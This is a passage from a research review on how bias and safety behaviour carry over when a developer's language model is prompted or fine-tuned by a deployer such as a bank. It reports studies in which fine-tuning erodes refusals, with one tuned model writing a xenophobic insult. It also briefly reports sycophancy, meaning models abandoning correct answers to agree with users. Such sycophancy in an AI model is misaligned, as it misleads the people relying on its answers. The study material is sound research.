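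However, skipping pre-training is not a realistic remedy. It cut accuracy on the comments from 94.3 to 67.4 per cent, and the errors of such a poor classifier may not be much of a guide to what a well-made, less biased model would do.

### Was SentDebias a fair test?

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues criticised the use of SentDebias with the pronoun-ranking test. SentDebias edits the model's output representations but not its inner layers. In the pronoun test, this mostly removes gender from "he" and "she" themselves, so the score falls even if "nurse" still has a female association.

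They then trained a simple classifier to detect gender in word representations. On one model, it could tell stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones almost as well after SentDebias as before. SentDebias had weakened the associations, but fine-tuning could still use them. This weakens the surgeon result, which may show only that SentDebias hides bias. It doesn't affect the result without pre-training, because a randomly initialized network starts without stereotypes.

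Tokpo and colleagues also tested SentDebias and two other methods on two models of the same type as RoBERTa, using the same biographies and a set of online comments. One of the other methods retrains the model on text in which words such as "he" and "she" are swapped. None of the three significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates when used alone. Changing the task data did, either by removing gendered words and names or by adding a copy of each text with the genders swapped. Swapping genders in both the pre-training and task data gave the best results on this measure, so the developer's work helped somewhat when the deployer also changed the task data.

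A different kind of upstream fix had earlier shown some promise. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa for an extra round with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim" when detecting hate speech. They then fine-tuned it again on new examples without the penalty, as a customer might. On artificial test sentences, a measure of unequal false positives fell from 21.5 to 10.0. The same extra training without the penalty lowered it only to 17.7.

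On real posts from the social network Gab, the gap hardly changed, falling from 35.6 to 34.3. In a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, the upstream treatment left the model slightly more biased than plain fine-tuning did. Applying the penalty in the final round of training was generally more effective, and on the artificial sentences it reduced the measure to 4.8. Jin and colleagues recommend the upstream treatment mainly because many customers lack the data or skill to apply the penalty themselves.

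### A study from inside a bank

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of the experiment in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They used the same biographies and comments, but replaced RoBERTa with BERT, a similar model with about 110 million parameters, and used 25 identity terms instead of 50.

Their results were much the same. Changing the model before fine-tuning had little effect, the fine-tuning data explained most of the downstream bias, and balancing "he" and "she" in that data didn't help. According to the paper's abstract, even slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data significantly affect a pre-trained model. This contradicts the paper's own rebalancing results.

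Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's representations for words close to "he" and "she", checked by hand that these related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from every biography. The new finding was that, after fine-tuning, the pre-trained model was less biased in every occupation. Together with Tokpo and colleagues' test of word removal, this suggests that how the biographies describe women matters more than how many women there are.

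They also tried to estimate gender when a dataset has no labels for it. They gave each word a "femaleness score" based on its position along a gender direction, then averaged the scores over each biography. This identified the subject's gender correctly 96 per cent of the time, though the task would have been easy if the biographies still contained their pronouns. A bank with no record of its applicants' sex might find this method useful for letters or other free text, but it would work much less well on loan files that are mostly numbers.

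Since the study reused the data and measures of Steed and colleagues, it would share any flaws in them. But it shows that a deployer with a model's parameters and labelled examples can run this kind of test itself.

### Different results with images

Two studies of image classifiers, which developers also pre-train and customers fine-tune, reached conclusions that at first seem opposed. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that bias could survive even in data designed to remove it. They explain why with a simple classifier that multiplies each input x by a set of weights w. For one example with the label y, fine-tuning adjusts the weights in proportion to

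(σ(w·x) − y) × x,

where σ turns the score into a probability. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, this product is zero for that feature too, and its weight never changes. A bank whose file contains no applicants from a certain region could not, in this simple setting, correct whatever the model had already learned about that region.

To test the idea, the researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large pre-training collection. The resulting model connected the square with dogs. After they fine-tuned it on new tasks, adding the square still caused mistakes, though less often when fine-tuning could change the whole network than when it could change only the last layer. They then scattered the square at random through the fine-tuning images, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias only when fine-tuning could change the whole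 network.

A more realistic test used photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers pre-trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. It learned to associate men with old age. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 faces from each group. Even when they fine-tuned the whole network, it remained more sensitive to gender than a model pre-trained on balanced data.

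Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agreed that models can inherit bias but found that deployers could often correct it with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data. One test used a model that detected bags under people's eyes. When women made up 20 per cent of the people with eye bags in the data, the fine-tuned model wrongly detected eye bags far more often on men than on women, and the false positive rates differed by 0.46. When the researchers chose the 1,024 fine-tuning images so that this share was 30 per cent, the gap fell to 0.27 and the model's overall performance score stayed at 0.88. At 40 per cent, the gap fell to 0.05 and the score to 0.85.

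Changing the mix of images usually means collecting more. Reweighting the existing images took less work but also achieved less. With weighting equivalent to 30 per cent, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network during fine-tuning. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment but not the face experiment, where bias persisted even when every layer could change. Part of the disagreement may be about degree, since balanced data can remove most of an inherited bias and still leave some. Wang and Russakovsky note that deployers may sometimes have to overcorrect. The result for frozen layers also matters to customers of hosted fine-tuning, because the provider decides which parts of the model their data can change.

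The amount of fine-tuning data also affected how much bias carried over. Wang and Russakovsky compared a model pre-trained to recognise gender with others pre-trained on less gendered features. When the models were fine-tuned to detect earrings, the difference in bias disappeared after about 512 images, but for eye bags it took about 4,096. If language models behave similarly, a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's minimum of ten examples will inherit more of the original model's bias than one fine-tuned on a large file.

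None of these studies explains why changing the mix worked for eye bags but failed for biographies. Perhaps it failed because biographies of women and men in the same job also differ in their wording, and changing how many there are of each doesn't change that.

### From small classifiers to current models

RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, was small even for 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier, has 175 billion, 1,400 times as many. RoBERTa had also had no post-training, so these experiments cannot show how well a developer's work at that stage lasts when a customer fine-tunes the model.

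The fine-tuning data also had an unusually strong influence in the biography task, because RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, enough to override much of what it had learned before. A deployer with a few hundred examples has less data to override it with, and one that only writes a prompt has even less. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) warn against applying the earlier results to prompted models, in which they found intrinsic and downstream bias to be strongly correlated.

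The biographies are also labelled with people's actual occupations, whereas the bank's labels are its officers' biased decisions. Removing gendered words would therefore probably help the bank less.

Finally, a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of answers, so it might overlook a woman who is a surgeon but can't write to her condescendingly. For models that write, a developer's work on stereotypes could reduce condescending text even where it doesn't improve error rates. Steed and colleagues stress that their results do not excuse developers from doing this work.

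## Later tests on generative models: prompting, unlearning and training checkpoints

Suppose that instead of fine-tuning, the bank writes a prompt that sets out its lending rules, adds three past applications as worked examples, and asks the model to decide. Steed and colleagues found that RoBERTa's stereotypes made little difference after fine-tuning on a large dataset. When the bank only prompts the model, stereotypes already in the developer's model are much more likely to affect the applicant.

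### The same stereotypes under a prompt

In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested four models: Mistral (7 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The models' developers had already post-trained all four to follow instructions. The researchers used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain a pronoun and two occupations with opposite gender stereotypes. Grammar determines which person the pronoun refers to in half of the sentences, while in the rest it could refer to either person, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late".

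The researchers first had each model continue a text and recorded which occupation it favoured. This was their measure of intrinsic bias. They then turned the same sentences into multiple-choice questions, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as the options, and asked them with no examples or with three. In each setting they calculated a *selection bias* for every occupation o:

SB(o) = P(model picks o | male pronoun) − P(model picks o | female pronoun)

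If a model picks "nurse" in 20 per cent of the sentences with "he" and 70 per cent of those with "she", the score for nurses is −50 percentage points. A score of 0 would mean the pronoun made no difference.

Across 40 occupations, scores from the two settings correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98 in every model, compared with the 0.43 that Steed and colleagues had found for occupations. The correlations stayed at or above 0.92 when the prompt asked for an answer that promotes gender equality or one that embraces misogyny.

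The correlation can be high even when the amount of bias falls. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions without examples. The correlation was still 0.94 because the bias followed much the same pattern across occupations. Some of the fall may come from the format, since only the multiple-choice version offers "Unknown" as an answer.

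In the smaller Llama model, bias on sentences with a clear answer fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points, but on ambiguous sentences it rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. The model used the evidence when there was some and otherwise guessed according to the stereotype. If lending works the same way, the applicants most at risk would be those whose files contain the least information.

The design makes a strong correlation likely. Both tests use the same parameters, sentences and measure, so they mostly show that a model which links nurses with "she" when it continues a sentence also does so when it answers a question. Mackraz and colleagues chose a single measure because earlier studies had used different measures for intrinsic and downstream bias, which could have hidden a real connection. But a bank needs to know whether a pronoun test predicts refused loans. That is a much larger inference, and Lum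 and colleagues found short artificial tests a poor guide even to realistic writing tasks.

### What a deployer can do with a prompt

To check whether post-training could explain the result, a follow-up by Sivakumar and colleagues in the same group compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning. Average intrinsic bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, but the pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Prompting the base models also gave correlations of at least 0.96.

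The follow-up extended the test to other characteristics, using questions such as which of two party guests was rude, but this evidence is weaker. The correlation for age was 0.98, but it comes from only two classes, old and not old, each measured five times. Ten points in two clusters will almost always give a correlation close to 1 or −1. The correlations for nationality and sexual orientation were only 0.42 and 0.47, and the paper presents only the characteristics with statistically significant results.

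The most useful part for a deployer is a comparison of prompts meant to reduce bias. Llama 3 8B's average bias was 27.8 points with no attempt to reduce it.

| Method | Average bias (points) | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reduce bias | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Request for an unbiased answer | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Asking the model to reconsider its answer | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, original words later | 5.7 | 0.69 |
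| Statement that most people in an occupation defy the stereotype | 9.3 | −0.47 |

Asking the model politely had little effect, and asking it to think again slightly worsened the results. The placeholder method, which has the model work through the question before it sees the original terms, did far better, but it lowered accuracy from 94.9 to 90.3 per cent. It also worked much less well in other models, where the correlation stayed at 0.88 (Llama 3 70B), 0.93 (Falcon) and 0.95 (Mistral).

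The last method adds a sentence such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women" to the prompt. This reversed the usual pattern in this model without reducing accuracy. Adding a harmless statement, such as that all people are alive, had almost no effect, so the reversal came from the content of the added sentence. Sivakumar and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and a bank, for example, could hardly use a prompt stating that most women repay their loans and most men don't.

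They also tried adding up to 100 worked examples, which is about as close as prompting gets to fine-tuning. Examples that contradicted stereotypes, with extra ones for the most biased occupations, reduced the average bias to 15.1 points. For sentences with a clear answer, the bias often changed direction. The overall correlation still didn't fall below 0.90. So a deployer that only prompts can reduce bias, but it has to find a method that works on its particular model, and that method may not work if it changes models.

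The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model respond to such prompts, though their evidence is mixed. Llama 3 70B did best of the four models on a reasoning test, but the placeholder method weakened its correlation less than it weakened Llama 3 8B's.

### Unlearning a stereotype before the deployer arrives

If prompts are unreliable, the developer could try to remove the stereotype from the model itself. In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), then adapted the models to tasks involving income, employment and credit. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*.

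Their method, *concept unlearning*, trains the model on questions such as "Who are wealthy?". Each question x comes with a stereotyped answer, here "men", and an opposite answer, "women". Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

L = λ₁ log P(stereotype | x) − λ₂ log P(opposite | x) + λ₃ [P(stereotype | x) − P(opposite | x)]² + λ₄ KL(original ‖ new)

Minimising the first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and minimising the second makes the opposite answer more likely. The squared term penalises any difference between the two probabilities. The last term measures how far the new model's answers to a separate set of general questions have moved from the original model's, and minimising it stops the training from damaging the model's other abilities.

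The squared term was essential in the smaller models. Without it, Gemma's probability of giving the stereotyped answer to questions about poverty fell from 81 per cent to zero, and its probability of giving the opposite answer rose to 100 per cent. A developer who checked only whether the original stereotype had gone would have missed that a new one had replaced it.

With all four terms, the gap between the two probabilities on questions about poverty fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi. The models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. The gap also narrowed on a test of broader social stereotypes that the training had not covered, though in Phi it fell only from 0.63 to 0.60.

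The researchers then adapted the models as a deployer would, using records turned into short texts ("hours-per-week is 46. sex is male."). They did this in two ways. In the first, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its numerical representation of each text. In the second, they used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

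The table gives the first version's results for LoRA. The approval gap is the difference between the shares of men and women who get a positive prediction. The error gap is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates. For the bank in the earlier example, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 and false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.10, the error gap would be 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.

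| Task | Model | Approval gap, before → after unlearning | Error gap, before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | Llama | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| | Gemma | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
| | Phi | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.318 → 0.288 |
| **Income** | Llama | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| | Gemma | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| | Phi | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |
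| **Credit** | Llama | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| | Gemma | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| | Phi | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Both gaps narrowed in eight of the nine rows, and in eight of nine with the frozen models, so the direction is fairly consistent. If unlearning had no effect, the chance of eight or more improvements in nine independent comparisons would be 10/512, or about 0.02, and the revised paper reports almost exactly this figure. But the comparisons are not really independent, because all three models were tested on the same three datasets.

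The improvements were less impressive in size. Unlearning removed 85 per cent of Gemma's stereotype gap on poverty questions, but the approval gap on the income task fell by only 3 per cent. The biggest changes, one of them for the worse, were on the credit dataset, which has just 1,000 records. About 70 per cent of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate than any of the three fine-tuned models. Their error gaps are therefore weak evidence about how a competent lending model would behave.

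Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish a "direct or monotonic relationship" between the two kinds of bias. A developer that halves its model's stereotype score can't promise customers any particular improvement in their decisions.

### Work by both sides

The most promising result came from combining unlearning with a change to the deployer's data. The researchers added a copy of each training record with the sex switched, a method that Tokpo and colleagues had also found useful. In the employment task with the frozen Llama model, adding these copies alone reduced the approval gap from 0.084 to 0.080, unlearning alone reduced it to 0.071, and the two together reduced it to 0.014. The other two frozen models gave similar results, and the error gap also narrowed. The effect mostly disappeared with LoRA, where the combination did no better than unlearning alone.

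Even the 0.014 needs careful interpretation, because 51 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women in the employment data have jobs, so perfect predictions would have a gap of 0.10. The error gap is the better measure here.

Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that developers should not leave bias reduction entirely to their customers. They also argue that a developer needs to run unlearning only once for all its customers, whereas each customer must create its own switched records, which doubles the training time.

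But the researchers knew what the models were for, which a developer often doesn't, and they added questions about income and employment to the unlearning data to match the later tasks. A developer could do this for a customer it knows to be a lender, but it might not guess which stereotypes matter to a landlord or a school. The experiments also covered only men and women, and used only tables of records turned into text.

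### When the stereotypes form

Unlearning starts from a finished model, but Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied when models acquire stereotypes during training. They examined over 780 *checkpoints*, copies of a model's parameters saved at different points in training. Few developers publish these, so the study depends on unusually open models such as OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI.

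One of their tests uses 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length. A model with no overall preference would score 50 per cent.

The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, developed as follows:

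| Point in training | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| After 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% |
| After 6.8% of pre-training | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% |
| After training on example answers | 59.1% |
| Finished model | 59.7% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the rise during pre-training happened in the first 6.8 per cent of that training, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues think the two are connected, because a model learns language from which words appear together, and stereotypes partly consist of those same patterns.

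To check this, they counted how often the words in each test sentence occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text, and compared that with the count expected by chance. The more strongly the words were associated in the text, the more the model tended to favour the stereotype. This link was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps and then persisted.

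The overall score combines categories that moved in opposite directions. Between the end of pre-training and the finished model, the preference for stereotypes fell from 59.5 to 56.3 per cent for race but rose from 53.2 to 57.9 per cent for nationality. Some categories are small, with only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so shifts of a few points in them may be due to chance.

### Why the researchers favour pre-training

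A model could keep the same score while arriving at it differently. The researchers therefore looked inside three small models before and after post-training. Take a sentence that calls people in Italy either "lazy" or "diligent". They first recorded the model's internal values as it read the sentence. Next they added random noise to the word "Italy", which weakened the preference for "lazy". Finally they put back one of the original internal values at a time and measured how much of the preference returned:

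recovery = (restored − corrupted) ÷ (original − corrupted)

A result of 1 means that the value restored the whole preference, and 0 means that it restored none of it. The same places in the network mattered before and after post-training. Values taken from the model before post-training also worked when the researchers inserted them into the post-trained model, and vice versa. Post-training seems to have left the mechanisms behind these stereotypes largely intact.

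Yahia and colleagues argue from this that developers need to intervene in pre-training to reduce bias effectively. If they are right, deployers can do very little about the source of the bias, and a developer that discovered it after release would face the most expensive repair.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that ordinary post-training doesn't remove these stereotypes, because the study didn't test post-training designed to remove them. Unlearning is designed to do that, and it sharply reduced stereotyped answers in models that had already finished pre-training.

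The study also found no reliable pre-training remedy. It compared 25 models that differed only in their training data, and their overall scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent. The choice of data therefore matters, but it is hard to know which data to choose. Leaving out text from Reddit reduced gender bias on two tests, but race bias fell on one test and rose on the other. A quality filter raised the overall score by 3.7 points with one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points with another.

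### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement with the 2022 experiments comes from how much the deployer's data can change the model. If a deployer only writes a prompt, a stereotyped answer must come from the model or the prompt. After fine-tuning on a large labelled dataset, the labels are another possible source, and in the biography task they had a stronger effect than the model. The unlearning results fit this reasonably well. In the income task, LoRA fine-tuning used tens of thousands of records, and applying unlearning to the model beforehand made only a small difference.

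The evidence is mixed on whether bias transfer weakens as adaptation gets heavier. In the employment task, unlearning reduced the approval gap by a larger proportion when the model stayed frozen than when the researchers used LoRA, but in the income task the reduction was proportionally larger with LoRA. No study has tested one model on one task at each level of adaptation, from prompting to full fine-tuning, using the same measures throughout.

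The studies also provide different kinds of evidence about cause. Steed and colleagues changed the stereotypes in a model and looked for a change in its decisions. Mackraz and colleagues compared two sets of scores from an unchanged model, and Sivakumar and colleagues state that such a correlation doesn't prove causation. An experiment that removes a stereotype, then tests whether prompted decisions improve, is still missing for prompted models. Unlearning would make it fairly easy.

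The checkpoint results don't contradict the RoBERTa experiments. They track the model's preference between sentences during the developer's own training, before any customer fine-tunes the model or uses it to make decisions. A model could keep its stereotypes through post-training, and those stereotypes could still lose most of their influence when a deployer trains it on 400,000 biographies. It could also keep them and behave well in conversation, because a model can assign a high probability to a sentence without saying it to a user.

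Other kinds of bias develop differently during training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied how models change their answers in response to misleading cues, including through *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user. In one family of models, the rate at which the model abandoned an answer it could otherwise get right rose from 5.3 per cent after pre-training to 57.7 per cent after the first stage of post-training. Post-training is therefore the obvious stage at which to address this bias. A developer that reports that it has "reduced bias" should say which bias it measured and at what stage.

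If the bank only prompts a model, its choice of model matters a great deal, and it should compare several before choosing. If it fine-tunes on its officers' decisions, starting with a less biased model may help only a little. In both cases it should test with its real prompt and realistic files, because a model that looks fair on bare test sentences can become biased when given the deployer's context.

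## What customer fine-tuning does to a developer's safety training, and attempts to preserve it

Suppose the bank also wants its model to answer customers' letters. The developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language, and the bank doesn't want to change that. It fine-tunes the model on several thousand polite, accurate replies. Researchers have found that even well-meant fine-tuning like this can undo part of the developer's safety training, although the effect looks less consistent in the latest measurements than it first did.

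### Toxic output before and after tuning

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested six small open-weight models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They gave each model 2,400 pieces of text to continue. Of these, 1,000 came at random from a standard collection, 1,000 came from the most toxic part of that collection, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. A separate classifier scored each continuation for hateful language from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

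They then fine-tuned each model on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic material. They used LoRA, the inexpensive method from the unlearning experiments, and made only one pass through the data. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations at each stage. Microsoft has not published its Phi models as they were before post-training.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After tuning on Dolly |
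|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, with no credible change in the sixth, Llama 2. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, it rose most of the way back to its level before post-training, and in the older Gemma it rose well above that level.

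Hawkins and his co-authors suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may undo the effects of post-training, in which case each model should move back towards its earlier rate. Or the models may learn new behaviour from Dolly, in which case they should all end up at a similar rate. The figures can't show which is right. The six models started between 0.6 and 6.3 per cent and finished close together, between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent, but their rates before post-training were also fairly close, so either explanation would fit.

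Some of the increases were on prompts about particular groups, with Phi-3's rate rising from 5 to 15 per cent on gender and Gemma 2's from 1 to 10 per cent on race. These estimates are rough because there were only 100 prompts on each subject. Still, the results suggest that a deployer can add representational harm to a model even when the fine-tuning data contains none.

The researchers also tested 12 models that other people had tuned and published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. On the most toxic prompts, the original Llama 3.1 produced toxic text 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.2 per cent for a version tuned for Chinese and 5.7 per cent for one tuned for German. A deployer could hardly have guessed from the models' purposes whether toxicity would rise or fall. None of the 12 came with published safety results.

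### Newer measurements

These models are now old, and toxicity is only one kind of harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuned models still refuse unsafe requests. They counted how many of a benchmark's 440 requests each model fulfilled. The requests cover 44 categories, including insults, social stereotypes and unqualified medical advice. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly or on Alpaca, a similar collection, after removing any questions about safety. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, which controls the chance elements of training.

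Every model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after tuning on any of the datasets, but the size of the increase was hard to measure precisely. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, otherwise identical copies of Llama fulfilled from 73 to 82 per cent of the requests. Testing the same copy repeatedly also gave different results. When the researchers asked one tuned model twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, it refused and criticised the request the first time, but wrote a xenophobic attack the second time.

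Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage came from the content of the data or from training itself. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training on the datasets' original answers, so the harm seems to come mainly from teaching the model something new. That is a problem for the bank, which fine-tunes the model for that purpose.

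*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Canadian institute, found a less uniform pattern. The researchers tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. They then looked at the version of each model that did best at its task, since a deployer would probably choose that one. After training on school mathematics problems, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, barely changed in Qwen3 8B, and fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent in Qwen3 4B. Harm typically rose during the first two passes through the data and then declined. Only the smallest model ended with an average increase.

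The result also depended on the test. Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on mathematics, looked safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another, so a deployer could honestly report either result.

The bank should pay particular attention to models trained to give very short answers. Some that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter did the same with safety questions, and the software judging the answers marked many of these letters as unsafe. Qwen3 4B so scored 48.7 per cent for harm after training on science questions, although much of its output was meaningless. A loan model that has learned to output only "approve" or "deny" could fail in the same way, and the bank would then learn almost nothing from its safety score about how it treats applicants. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the task.

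### Who has to repeat the safety test

A developer's pre-release test applies only to the parameters the model had when it was tested. Fine-tuning changes those parameters or adds to them, so somebody has to test the model again. With open weights, only the bank or its vendor has the tuned model to test.

On a hosted service, the host can test the fine-tuned model, and OpenAI does so in the 13 categories described earlier. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the pattern of results was very different from that of the open models. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during the training or when the model answers. Such measures may protect the public, but they make it harder for a customer to learn what its training did. Partway through the tests, OpenAI warned the researchers that their account appeared to be producing political campaign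 material, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's requests concern political persuasion. The researchers had to leave those requests out, and a deployer's thorough testing of a hosted model may likewise be mistaken for abuse.

One test run isn't enough either, because the results vary so much. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs with every setting users will be able to change. A large bank could manage this, but a small lender may have nobody who knows how. Like OpenAI's 13 categories, these tests don't cover unequal loan decisions.

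The deployer could instead try to protect the safety training when it fine-tunes. SafeLoRA treats the difference between the developer's model before and after post-training as the direction of "safety". After fine-tuning, it adjusts any changes that depart too far from that direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally reduced harmful answers in the Llama models but also lowered accuracy, by about nine percentage points in one case. When Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned on science questions, even the safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers slightly more often than the ordinarily tuned model (6.6 against 5.7 per cent) and was ten points less accurate. SafeLoRA needs no extra data, but it needs the model from before post-training, so a deployer couldn't use it on Microsoft's Phi models.

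### Four methods aimed at bias

Other researchers have tried to reduce bias specifically, in ways that divide the work differently between developer and deployer.

| Method | Developer's work | Deployer's work |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra training before release** | Train on labelled examples of a similar task while discouraging reliance on group terms or dialect | Fine-tune as usual |
| **Frozen module** | Train a small add-on against one kind of bias, such as gender bias | Insert the add-on and keep it fixed during fine-tuning |
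| **Worst-group objective** | None | Change the training objective and mark each text with the kind of bias it concerns |
| **Text cleaning** | None | Compile word lists, remove stereotypes, rewrite sentences and check the results |

### Extra training before release

The method that Jin and colleagues tested on RoBERTa, which helped on artificial sentences but hardly at all on real posts, asks least of the customer. The developer first trains the model on a task such as detecting hate speech, minimising

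prediction error + α × Σ φ(w, x)².

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction for text x when the group word w is deleted. Suppose deleting "Muslim" from a harmless sentence lowers its hate score from 0.7 to 0.2. Then φ is 0.5, and the sentence adds 0.25α to the quantity that training tries to reduce. After training, the developer discards the last layer, which produces the categories, and releases the rest. The customer adds a new last layer and fine-tunes the whole model without any penalty.

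A penalty on a few words may not suit a bias tied to a person's whole way of writing. For African American English, the researchers also trained a second network to recognise the dialect from the main model's internal representations, and trained the main model to make that network fail.

In a more realistic test, the developer trained on posts from Stormfront and the customer on posts from Gab. On the artificial sentences, the measure of unequal false positives was 20.0 after ordinary fine-tuning without the developer's stage. Adding that stage reduced it to 14.0 without the penalty and 12.2 with it, so most of the improvement came from the additional training rather than the penalty. When the customer applied the penalty itself, the measure was 4.2.

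On dialect bias, the technique worked better when the developer applied it than when the customer did. The researchers tested the customer's model on tweets in African American English that they assumed to be harmless. It correctly passed 81.2 per cent of them after the developer's stage with the second network, 78.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 77.5 per cent when the customer used the technique directly. The gain from the developer's stage is small, but a deployer could benefit from it without having any dialect labels.

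A developer using this method has to guess the customer's task fairly well. The method backfired in the pronoun experiment, where the developer's stage had used a very different task, predicting occupations. A general-purpose developer would also want to treat several biases at once. When Jin and colleagues treated three together, one version of the method produced a model that was useless for the pronoun task in five of six runs.

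They also tried freezing the released model so that the customer's training could change only the last layer. This lowered the measure from 12.2 to 7.8 when the customer trained on Gab posts, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 with Stormfront posts. In the dialect test, the share of tweets passed correctly fell from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent. The researchers think a frozen model may be too inflexible, making the last layer rely on simple and misleading cues.

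### A small module that stays frozen

*PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) freezes only a small part of the model. The developer takes text about one characteristic, such as gender, swaps words such as "he" and "she", and trains a small add-on module on the result. The customer inserts the module, freezes its parameters and fine-tunes the rest of the model on its own task. Freezing the module is meant to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what it learned.

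They tried four kinds of module on BERT, the older model used in the study from inside a bank. The best was *prompt tuning*, whose module is a short series of learned numbers placed in front of every input. On the biographies from the RoBERTa experiments, it reduced the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from 13.1 to 12.0, while accuracy fell only from 81.3 to 81.1 per cent. Two of the other modules slightly widened the gap. On the Gab posts, prompt tuning cut the difference in false positive rates from 1.01 to 0.54 on the paper's scale.

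However, each module had been trained on text from the same dataset that the "customer" then used. A developer that can't see the bank's files couldn't do this. When the researchers moved the hate speech module to a different dataset, the difference in false positives stayed at 0.34 with prompt tuning. Agarwal and colleagues describe the transferred modules as comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, but a module meant to reduce bias should do better. Prompt tuning gave a more encouraging result on a test of whether a model draws unjustified conclusions about gender, where it raised the share of properly neutral answers from 2 to 21 per cent. None of the other modules improved that share.

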